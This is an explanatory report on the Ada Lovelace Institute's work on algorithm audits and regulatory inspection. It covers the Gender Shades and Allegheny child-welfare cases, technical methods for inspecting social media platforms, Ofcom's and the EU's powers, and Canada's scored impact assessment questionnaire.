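# The Ada Lovelace Institute's research on auditing and inspecting algorithms

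## Choosing what kind of assessment an algorithm needs

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established it in early 2018 with partners such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society. Since 2020 the Institute has published studies on how outsiders, regulators and governments can check what an algorithm does and hold its makers and users to account.

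In this work, an algorithmic system is software that uses one or more algorithms to make or support decisions, together with the people and the organisation around it. The definition includes the people because a risk score, for example, has no effect until somebody acts on it. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The Institute uses this definition, which goes back to the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Ethics and accountability in practice*, the outline of its research programme. Publishing a list of ethical principles does not by itself make a company accountable in this sense, because it gives nobody the power to question the company or penalise a breach.

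By 2020 many people were calling for checks on algorithms, usually under the name "algorithm audit" or "algorithmic impact assessment". The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had called for audits in a popular book, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was drafting an auditing framework. But they did not all mean the same thing by "audit". Computer scientists had borrowed the word from social science, where it refers to an experiment that detects discrimination. To most other people it suggested a financial audit, which is a full check of an organisation's accounts.

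The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (April 2020) aimed to clarify this for policymakers. The Institute wrote it with DataKind UK, a charity whose volunteers, mostly data scientists from industry, help social organisations use data. The two organisations concluded from the literature and conversations with experts that the two popular terms covered four different practices.

### Four approaches

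| Approach | When | Who does it | Access | Older practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After launch | Researchers, journalists, civil society groups | Inputs and outputs | Social science audit studies |
| Regulatory inspection | After launch, possibly ongoing | Regulators, audit professionals | Data, documents, staff and sometimes code, through legal powers or cooperation | Financial and other regulatory audits |
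| Algorithmic risk assessment | Before launch, possibly repeated | Creators or buyers of the system | Internal, including non-public details | Environmental and data protection impact assessments |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | After launch | Researchers, policymakers | Records of the people affected | Evaluations of public policy |

A bias audit tests one hypothesis. In the original audit studies, researchers sent employers identical job applications under different names and compared the replies. Auditors of an algorithm similarly choose a characteristic such as race or sex, feed the system suitable inputs (with automated requests, fake accounts or volunteers) and compare the outputs. They do not need the operator's permission, which keeps them independent. But they learn only about the characteristic they chose, and there are few agreed benchmarks for how much difference counts as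 bias. In *Understanding the impact of algorithms*, DataKind UK compared bias audits to home Covid tests, because both are better at confirming a problem than ruling one out.

In a regulatory inspection, inspectors check whether a whole system complies with a law or norm, such as equality legislation. They may run a bias audit as part of this, but they can also interview developers, demand data and watch how staff use the results. The Institute and DataKind UK advised against relying on code alone, since reading it is slow and reveals little about a large system. Regulatory inspection comes closest of the four approaches to Bovens's definition, because a regulator with the right powers can insist on an answer and impose a penalty. However, a system can comply with every rule the inspectors apply and still do its job badly.

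The people who build or buy a system carry out an algorithmic risk assessment before putting it to use. They work out whom it could affect and what could go wrong, and propose ways to reduce the risk. Canada's government, for example, requires its departments to complete an online questionnaire. An assessment at this stage can lead to design changes before anyone is harmed. But it is a forecast, and the people making it often have an interest in going ahead with the system. If they don't publish it, outsiders have no way to question them.

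An algorithmic impact evaluation measures how a system has affected a population once it is in use. Evaluators need the operator's records and a credible estimate of what would have happened without the system. Evaluations also come late, and often nobody has to act on the findings. The Institute and DataKind UK cite Facebook, which commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar and then acted against the recommendations.

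### Gender Shades

The best-known bias audit of the period, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In April and May 2017, the researchers tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They suspected that a single accuracy figure for each service hid differences between groups. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 to 86 per cent of the two existing photo collections they examined, so they gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive label for each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

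| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the collection but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photography explained the disparity. They looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was high and the parliament included people of many skin types, and found the same pattern. It remained unclear why the services failed, because the companies did not disclose their training data.

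Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the portraits through the services again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as per cent. IBM's rate fell from 34.7 to about 17 per cent, Face++'s from 34.5 to about 4, and Microsoft's from 20.8 to about 1.5. The Institute and DataKind UK repeated the range with a per cent sign, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it was, since even IBM, which improved the least, halved its error rate for this group.

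Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. The timing of the new releases supports the view that naming a company in public makes it fix its product, but the comparison cannot show that Amazon and Kairos improved less, because nobody had measured them in 2017. The companies named in the first audit could also have reassembled the portraits from the published description and tuned their software to them.

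### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

*Examining the Black Box* uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as its example of an impact evaluation. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool in August 2016 for the staff who answer its child-protection hotline. When someone reported a concern, such as neglect or a parent's drug use, the first version of the tool used county records to estimate, for each child, the risk that someone would refer them again and the risk that the county would remove them from home. The screener saw only the household's highest score, on a scale from 1 to 20, and then recommended either an investigation ("screen in") or none ("screen out"). The tool did not cover allegations of abuse, because state law requires the county to investigate all of them.

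The county hired two Stanford researchers to measure the tool's effect. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action or the child was referred again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if the child was not referred again within 60 days.

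The results were mixed. The accuracy of decisions to investigate rose from 42.9 to 46.6 per cent. Nearly all of the gain was for white children, from 39.3 to 46.4 per cent, while the figure for Black children barely changed (47.3 to 47.5). The accuracy of decisions not to investigate fell from 85.0 to 84.3 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Screeners had been investigating a shrinking share of referrals before the launch, and the decline largely stopped afterwards. The county had also hoped for more consistent decisions, but the researchers found no significant change among the eleven screeners they could compare, and noted that eleven were probably too few to detect one.

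Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also fitted trend lines to the monthly figures before and after the launch. In this analysis, the accuracy of decisions to investigate rose by about 10 percentage points when the tool arrived, then fell by about half a point a month. Overall, they estimated that the county correctly picked out about 24 more children a month for investigation, which they called "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes".

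Even this is hard to interpret, because the county changed other rules at the same time. It had required home visits to households with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. It also gave call screeners a larger part in decisions. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and these changes. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment, and a second referral may depend more on the neighbours than on the family. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that if people report Black families more readily, a correct decision to leave such a family alone can look like a mistake. The county later stopped using re-referral as a target for the tool's predictions because, as it explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive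 Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

The Institute and DataKind UK also reported a concern that the Stanford study had lent legitimacy to such tools and so encouraged their spread in children's services. The county's presentation of the study gives this some support. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups, and smaller gains in accuracy for Black children. In its summary, the county said the tool had reduced racial disparities. Both statements rest largely on the same numbers, which show that the rate for white children rose until it nearly matched the rate for Black children. The county's press release of May 2019 led with the improvement in accuracy. This doesn't prove that other agencies bought similar tools because of the study, but it shows how easily an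 operator can present a cautious evaluation as an endorsement.

Later evidence is somewhat more favourable. The same Stanford researchers studied records up to March 2021, and the county summarised their work in a second *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). Removals of children within six months of an investigation fell. The racial gap in removals apparently closed, but of the three racial gaps in the county's table, only the one in opened cases narrowed by a statistically significant amount. The share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 per cent, but it also fell by 18 per cent for abuse allegations, where the tool played no part, so the tool was probably not the cause.

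### One tool, four questions

The Allegheny tool also shows why it matters which assessment a policymaker asks for. A bias audit might test whether the tool gives a Black child a higher score than a white child with an otherwise identical record. Unlike *Gender Shades*, this audit would need the county's help, since an outsider cannot submit invented families to a child-protection hotline. If the scores matched, the auditors would know that the software treats equal records equally, but not whether the records were fair in the first place or what screeners did with the scores.

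Screeners often overrode the tool. By the county's figures, they investigated only 61 per cent of the children whose scores fell in the "mandatory" range, where investigation was the default. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports something similar from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to fit the score. A test of the algorithm's inputs and outputs would not show how workers use its scores.

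Regulatory inspectors would ask whether the county was acting lawfully, including whether it may use these records for this purpose and whether a family can challenge a decision. They would want to see the hotline in operation. A consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, did some of this in a process evaluation for the county. The evaluation examined how the tool had changed the screeners' job, according to the county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. However, a consultant on contract cannot compel disclosure or impose a penalty. An inspection that found no breach would also not show whether children were any safer.

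A risk assessment would have been done before the August 2016 launch, to identify what might go wrong. At launch, the county produced a score only if a child in the referral already had a county record. Newborns and infants, who suffer the highest rates of maltreatment and death, often had no record, even where their parents had long histories with the county. A risk assessment ought to catch this sort of flaw. The county dropped the restriction at the end of November 2016. It did commission an ethical analysis, by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, but the version in its collection *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) is dated April 2017, some months after the launch.

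Finally, the Stanford evaluators asked what had changed for children on average. Their findings would stand even if the county had no legal right to the data. Similarly, staff might ignore a tool whose scores are perfectly even-handed, so that it changes nothing. A good result under one approach is therefore weak evidence of how a tool would fare under the other three.

### What was missing in 2020

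The Institute and DataKind UK warned policymakers that many of these approaches were not "ready to roll out". They considered bias audits the most established, though limited in scope. Regulators had no developed method for inspecting algorithms. Risk assessments and impact evaluations had long been used in other fields, but there was little evidence that they worked for algorithms.

The authors asked for different evidence on each kind of assessment. For bias audits, they wanted repeated tests, because operators keep updating their software, and more studies like Raji and Buolamwini's of what happens to a system after an audit. For inspections, they wanted to know which legal powers and skills regulators lacked. They had found no published case study of Canada's questionnaire in use, or of a similar process proposed by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, and they asked public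 bodies to record whether such exercises changed any decisions. They also called for more published impact evaluations, with independent review of both the evaluation and the system. The Allegheny case supports the call for independent review, because the county chose the evaluators, paid them and wrote the summary that most people would read.

### Whether the terms caught on

On a page about the report's influence, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists two documents that cite it, a joint letter to the European Commission and a January 2021 paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The Institute also believes that the report led five organisations, including Demos and the Open Rights Group, to write "inspection" instead of "audit" in a joint briefing, but the briefing is confidential, so outsiders cannot check this. Citations alone do not show that anyone adopted the report's four categories.

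SCL (2020), a British society for technology lawyers, announced the report within days, and Gupta (2021) summarised it for readers of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but terminology in the wider field remained unsettled. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded, introduced a 2022 paper by saying that algorithmic audits "remain poorly defined". New York City's council used the term "bias audit" in a 2021 hiring law, but for a compulsory test. The Institute also changed its own terms, using "technical audit" in a 2021 report with two partners for what it had called a bias audit a year earlier.

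The Institute kept the term "regulatory inspection". *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* describes how the Institute held a series of workshops on the open questions about regulators' powers and skills. The first workshop led to a briefing on social media platforms.

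## Inspecting a social media platform: six technical methods

The Ada Lovelace Institute ran the workshop on 6 August 2020 with Reset, an organisation that works on regulating technology companies. The test case was Covid-19 misinformation, and regulators, academics and other experts considered two situations: a recommendation algorithm that spreads false claims about the virus, and a moderation algorithm that fails to catch them.

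In the resulting briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms*, the two organisations sorted the evidence an inspector would need into policies, processes and outcomes. A policy is what the company says it will do about harmful content, a process is how its staff and software carry out the policy, and an outcome is what happens on the platform. Outcomes can differ from what the policies and processes are meant to achieve. Facebook worked with outside fact-checkers, for example, but the campaign group Avaaz found that 41 per cent of the Covid misinformation it analysed on the platform carried no warning label, although the fact-checkers had debunked much of it.

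A company can supply evidence of all three by handing over documents and figures, and by letting inspectors interview its staff. But documents describe what is supposed to happen, companies can choose which figures to report, and employees may feel pressure to protect their employer. An inspector therefore needs ways of observing the platform directly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) reviews six methods for a technical audit, the part of an inspection that examines code or collects data on a system's behaviour. Academics and journalists had developed most of them without any legal powers, so the Institute also considered what a regulator could add. It mainly had in mind Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which was about to start regulating online safety.

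### Surveys and public data

The simplest method is to ask users what they have seen. In Ofcom's survey of May 2020, half the respondents said they came across false or misleading information about Covid at least weekly, and social media was one of the main sources they named. Surveys can help a regulator decide where to look, and a regulator can afford a large and varied sample, including groups that are expensive to recruit, such as children. But people forget, give the answer they think the researcher wants, or avoid sensitive subjects, and they can't identify a claim as false if they believed it.

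In a scraping audit, a program copies the contents of a platform's web pages. Auditors can use this data to answer descriptive questions, such as how many results for a search term contain a false claim. Hannák and colleagues (2017) scraped workers' profiles, ratings and search rankings from two freelance marketplaces, TaskRabbit and Fiverr. They labelled the workers' race and gender by hand, then used regression to test whether either was associated with a worker's rating or search ranking.

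Scraping cannot show causes, because the auditor only observes. Hannák's team, for example, had no data on where workers lived. Customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, but in a segregated city, distance and race are correlated, so either could explain a gap between racial groups. A scraper also records the combined output of the whole platform. If it collects many harmful posts, the auditor can't tell whether the recommendation algorithm promoted them, the moderation algorithm missed them or a human reviewer let them through.

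Scraping also has practical problems. A small change to a page's layout can break a scraper, and a scraper without a user account cannot collect personalised feeds. Scraping may also breach a platform's terms of service. Court rulings in 2020 and 2021 eased American researchers' fear of prosecution under a computer crime law. A regulator with an explicit power to scrape would avoid these legal risks. The Institute considered a requirement for platforms to make scraping easier, but this would also help companies such as Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from photographs scraped from social media.

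An application programming interface (API) lets an outside program request data from a platform directly, which is more reliable than copying web pages. The Institute's example is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru sent portraits of members of parliament to commercial APIs. But the company decides what the API supplies, and the data may differ from what users see. A regulator could order a platform to build an API that only the regulator can use. For instance, the API might provide the feeds of a sample of users, with names removed but ages kept. The platform's engineers would need time to build it, and the regulator would still have to check the data against the website.

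### Fake accounts

Auditors can study personalised recommendations by writing sock puppets, which are programs that pose as users, and recording what the platform shows each one. Because the auditors control how the accounts behave, they can change one characteristic and keep the rest the same, which makes the method similar to an experiment.

Asplund and colleagues (2020) used sock puppets to look for race and gender discrimination in online housing advertisements. They gave each browser profile a history of visits to the websites most popular with a particular demographic group, then compared the number and content of the adverts the profiles received. To check that the profiles were convincing, they tested whether profiles that differed only in the characteristic of interest received different adverts in a category typical of the group.

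This check matters because a platform may not infer the identity the auditor intended. Platforms also try to detect and block automated accounts, and a script only approximates a real person. The Institute suggested that Ofcom encourage platforms to let auditors choose characteristics and simulate profiles that the platforms' own algorithms would infer to have them.

An auditor could misread the results. Suppose, for example, that a regulator creates fifty accounts with a stated age of 13 and fifty with a stated age of 30, programs them all to behave alike and records 200 recommendations to each. On average, 6 per cent of the recommendations to the younger accounts are harmful, compared with 4 per cent for the older ones. The standard deviation across accounts is 5 percentage points in each group.

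The gap is 2 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the regulator repeated the exercise, is √(5²/50 + 5²/50) = 1 point, so the result is borderline. A careless auditor might pool the recommendations and treat all 20,000 as independent. The standard error would then be √(0.06 × 0.94/10,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/10,000), or about 0.3 points, and the gap would look beyond doubt.

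| What the auditor counts | Number in each group | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.4 to 2.6 |

The second calculation is wrong because recommendations to the same account depend on one another. If an account plays one harmful video, the algorithm may offer it many more. If recommendations were independent, the accounts' percentages would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but it is 5. An average of 4 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points means that most accounts see little harmful content and a few see a lot, so those few could produce much of the gap.

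The regulator would therefore do better to add accounts than to record for longer. With 200 accounts in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points, whereas recording 800 recommendations for each of the original accounts would reduce it to only about 0.96.

### Real volunteers

A crowd-sourced audit uses real people instead of fake accounts. They agree to let auditors record what they see, usually through a browser extension. For its Citizen Browser project, the news organisation The Markup paid more than 2,000 Americans to install a special browser that collected what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The Markup then published a tool that compares the news posts shown to different groups, such as Trump and Biden voters.

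In the hypothetical example, volunteers would show whether real 13-year-olds see anything like 6 per cent harmful content, because their feeds would reflect friends and viewing habits that no script reproduces. But real teenagers and adults watch different things, so the auditor could no longer attribute a gap between the two groups to age alone. The Markup likewise warned that its own results did not prove Facebook had aimed particular content at particular groups. A regulator would need both volunteers and fake accounts to find out how much harmful content children see and whether the platform treats them differently from adults.

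The projects in the Institute's review recorded only desktop use, which would be a serious gap in a study of children who mostly use phones. The tools also rely on scraping, so they break easily. The Markup reported in 2021 that a change to Facebook's news feed had blocked its data collection. Here too, a regulator could pay for a representative panel. It could also order the platform to record the feeds of consenting users, but then the regulator would have to trust the company's data.

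### Reading the code

In a code audit, experts read a system's source code or run it on chosen inputs. This can reveal what the engineers designed the system to do and sometimes uncovers an error. Matthews and colleagues (2019) examined a program that matches DNA samples in criminal cases. They found an undisclosed function that discarded some data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match.

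The Institute expected much less from reading the code of a social media platform. An algorithm designed to hold users' attention may show self-harm videos to children even though nobody wrote code instructing it to. What it shows depends on what it has learned from users' behaviour and on which posts are available, and neither is in the code. Platforms are also so large that individual engineers rarely understand how all the parts work. The Institute thought an inspector would probably learn about as much by interviewing the engineers.

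Code audits are more useful for explaining a problem that another method has found than for finding one. (In one heading, the 2021 report mistakenly states the opposite, that code audits identify problems "but not causes".) The Institute recommended starting with pseudocode, a plain-English description of each step, and checking it against the real code where necessary. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, so few independent auditors have been able to inspect it. A regulator could demand access, but it would have to prevent leaks that might help people evade moderation.

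### What the Institute asked for

The Institute urged lawmakers to give regulators explicit powers to interview staff, demand documents and carry out technical audits, including continuous monitoring, whenever they saw fit. Regulators would also need money to hire data scientists and other specialists. Participants in the 2020 workshop had warned that governments could misuse such powers to suppress speech, and suggested an independent body to review the regulator's work.

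The 2021 recommendations also covered independent auditors, many of whom had told the Institute that platforms treated them as adversaries. The Institute wanted regulators to be able to make platforms share data with academics and civil society groups, and to fine companies that obstructed independent audits. It also hoped regulators would approve private auditors and so create a market for them.

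### Ofcom's powers in use

Parliament has since given Ofcom most of the powers that the Institute wanted for regulators. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can issue an information notice requiring a company to hand over existing information or generate new information. With seven days' notice, it can also require the company to let an official watch an algorithm working in real time, or view the results of a test that Ofcom has specified. In principle, such a test could use the simulated profiles that the Institute proposed.

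Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert at the company's expense if it suspects a breach or a risk of one, and can question employees during an investigation. In some circumstances it can enter and audit business premises without a warrant, according to *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Bristows. Ignoring an information notice is a criminal offence, as is knowingly giving a false answer. Together, these powers cover policies, processes and outcomes, but only Ofcom has them, so they don't help independent auditors. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a scheme for researchers' access.

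The first court case about the information power concerned notices that Ofcom sent to Meta, TikTok and X in February 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reported that Ofcom had asked how many posts the platforms removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. X called its notice the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator. Meta said the request had no clear regulatory purpose, and TikTok accused Ofcom of bypassing a separate monitoring regime with its own safeguards.

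The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October 2026. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the judges held that the separate regime concerns what platforms must publish, whereas Ofcom wanted this information for its own work and might not be allowed to publish it. They also found that Ofcom had kept an open mind and consulted before issuing the notices. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reported that the companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

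The ruling strengthens Ofcom's position, but it came eight months after the notices. The notices were also requests for the companies' own figures, a kind of evidence that participants in the 2020 workshop considered hard to verify. The penalties for false answers help, but a company can still count harmful content in a way that makes it look better.

Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it had fined a pornography provider £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. In July it had opened an investigation into TikTok, mainly over how the company works out users' ages. La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026) quotes Ofcom as telling companies that infer age from behaviour to switch to better methods or prove that their current methods are highly effective.

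None of these cases is known to have involved watching or testing a recommendation algorithm. Ofcom published guidance on remote viewing in February 2025, and Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* mentions examining recommendations made to children as a possible use. Ofcom may have watched or tested one of these algorithms without announcing it, but the public record so far consists mainly of requests for data and disputes over age checks.

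Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that the regulator had brought in 450 people for online safety, according to the transcript of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He still wanted more resources, and described Ofcom's head of legal as "one of two against 50 lawyers" from the three companies.

At a hearing in November 2026, transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the relevant duties took effect. Ofcom's powers had therefore not produced a measurable improvement by then, though the reason may lie more in the duties or the companies' response than in inspection.

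### Yearly audits in the European Union

The European Union instead requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, under its Digital Services Act. The auditors' reports go to the European Commission, which can take action against a platform. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The paper compared how the auditors checked the same rules on recommendations, children and advertising.

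They found large differences. The Act bans advertising to children based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Facebook, EY took this to mean the age the user had given, although children often lie about it. For YouTube, EY reported that the company sorted adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures and did not explain how it had checked this.

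The auditors also had to check whether users could change how a platform chose their recommendations. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the option existed and was easy to find. For YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but did not measure the size of the effect. KPMG said it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the period. Auditors have a reason not to look too closely, because TikTok received a negative conclusion where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar gaps in the evidence.

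Solarova and colleagues trace the weakness to methods borrowed from financial auditing, in which auditors confirm that a control exists and works on the day they examine it, but a recommendation algorithm keeps changing as it learns from new data. They propose adding tests with simulated users, much like the Institute's sock puppets. In one such test cited in their paper, an auditor who relied on TikTok's own explanations would have been misled, because the platform attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

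The study covers only the first round of audits and the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain more technical work, and later audits may be better. It was also written by specialists in the methods it recommends. But the quotations from the reports still show that auditors applied very different standards of proof to the same rules.

The Digital Services Act also lets researchers studying a very large platform's risks to society request its public data and, once a national regulator has vetted them, some of its internal data. The rules for internal data came into force only in October 2025. That month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made even public data too difficult for researchers to obtain. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. This is close to the penalty the Institute had recommended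 four years earlier, though the Commission imposed it, not a British regulator.

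## Making accountability policies work in government

Governments use algorithmic systems, for example to rank social-care cases or look for benefit fraud, so they need rules for their own departments as well as for companies. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, was the first study to compare such rules across countries. The Open Government Partnership is an international body whose members, then 78 countries and 76 local governments, work with civil society groups on plans for more open government.

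The researchers built a database of more than 40 policies from more than 20 national and local governments. They interviewed officials and members of civil society who had worked closely on policies in the UK, the Netherlands, France, New Zealand, Canada, Chile, Amsterdam and New York City. They also held a workshop and a roundtable, and reviewed earlier studies.

Most of the evidence came from North America and Europe. Few of the policies were more than two or three years old, so the study did not measure whether they worked. It also left out journalism, whistleblowing and campaigning, which can hold governments to account without any official policy. The interviewees knew what had got in their way, but many were describing policies they ran themselves, so their accounts are better evidence about obstacles than about results.

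### Eight kinds of policy

| Policy | Example | How it should produce accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | The UK's Data Ethics Framework | Officials, and sometimes the public, have a standard to judge an agency against |
| Bans and moratoria | Morocco's moratorium on facial recognition | Nobody may use the technology until safeguards exist |
| Public transparency | Helsinki's online register | People learn that a system exists and can demand reasons for its use |
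| Impact assessments | Canada's questionnaire | An agency identifies risks in advance and faces stricter rules if they are high |
| Audits and inspection | The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 report on algorithms | An independent body reports how a system works and what is wrong with it |
| Oversight bodies | West Midlands Police's ethics committee | Outsiders monitor an agency and recommend changes or, if they have the power, impose them |
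| Rights to hearing and appeal | EU data protection law | A person can learn of a decision, give evidence and challenge it |
| Procurement conditions | Amsterdam's standard contract clauses | A supplier that breaks its promises on fairness or transparency is liable |

Several of these policies lack the forum that Bovens's definition requires. A register gives people information, but somebody else has to act on it. The West Midlands committee can only advise the police. But an appeal can overturn a decision, and a contract gives a city a legal claim against its supplier.

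Policies also worked differently in practice than their designers had imagined. Impact assessments were originally meant to involve the people affected in deciding what counted as a harm, but most agencies completed the assessments on their own, and many did not publish them.

Audits were the least settled of the eight kinds of accountability policy. National audit offices in Sweden, the Netherlands and France had examined algorithms as part of their general work, and the UK's data protection regulator encouraged organisations to audit their own AI systems. But governments had not made audits a standard requirement for public-sector algorithms, and audits were still done case by case.

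### Six checks

The joint study identified six conditions that help a policy work. An official could turn them into questions to ask before adopting one.

1. What makes agencies comply? Without a legal duty, they can drop the policy when political interest fades. Most governments had relied on voluntary schemes or executive orders, because legislation is slow. Officials said that the fear of bad publicity also helped.
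2. Do agencies know what the policy covers? Policies referred variously to "algorithms", "automated decision systems" and "data analytics", which left agencies unsure whether they had to comply. The study recommended covering any system that automates, aids or replaces human decision-making.
3. Does it apply to the right systems? A narrow policy misses harmful systems and a broad one wastes limited staff time. Some rules in EU data protection law apply only to fully automated decisions. Rules like that would miss the Allegheny tool, because a screener makes the final choice.
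4. Can the intended readers use what the agency publishes? Source code may help a programmer, but a benefit claimant needs a plain explanation. Agencies sometimes have good reason to withhold details that fraudsters could exploit, but the study warned against accepting this argument too readily.
5. Have the people affected had a say? Otherwise officials may overlook harms that those people could have described. Computer Weekly noted that only a minority of the policies had a clear strategy for public engagement, and named New Zealand's charter and an Oakland surveillance law as exceptions.
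6. Who is responsible for each part of the system? If several agencies and suppliers share it, a component from a subcontractor may escape the policy altogether.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, a decision about a client. Departments have since published many completed assessments.

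The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that, as of October 2025, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level.

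| Impact level | Score (%) | Outside experts to consult | Must a human make the final decision? | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | None | No | No special approval |
| II | 26–50 | At least one | No | No special approval |
| III | 51–75 | At least one | Yes | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100 | At least two | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

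The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. The number of experts comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. The department gets no deduction for 59 mitigation points, but 60 points meets the 80 per cent threshold and lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45 per cent. The system then drops to Level II, where it loses one of the directive's main safeguards, the requirement that a human make the final decision.

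The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. For a mitigation question this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for a risk question, it means a department that hasn't investigated a risk can get a lower score than one that investigated and found a problem.

### How Canada does on the six checks

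The directive binds departments, but it is an administrative rule, not an act of Parliament. Non-compliance can lead to any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the law on public finances. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) now requires departments to publish the assessment, and at least a summary of the expert review, before they launch a system. The amendments also extended the directive to internal decisions such as hiring.

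Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has unusually clear definitions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of systems that are covered and systems that are not. A program that summarises a client's file for an officer is covered, even if the officer makes the decision, but a spam filter or a chatbot that directs people to government websites is not. The directive also covers simple rule-based software if it replaces or assists human judgment.

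The directive's scope has larger gaps. It applies to about 97 institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose founding law exempts it. National security systems are also exempt, though the government advises departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. The directive covers systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly changes them.

The directive's transparency rules require notices in plain language and, for riskier systems, an explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service. The assessments themselves are more useful to researchers and journalists. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance model is 20 pages long. The model sorts a backlog of claims awaiting recalculation so that officers can focus on those where the result is likely to matter. Readers can learn why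 the department wanted the model and question whether a wrong prediction might cost a claimant money.

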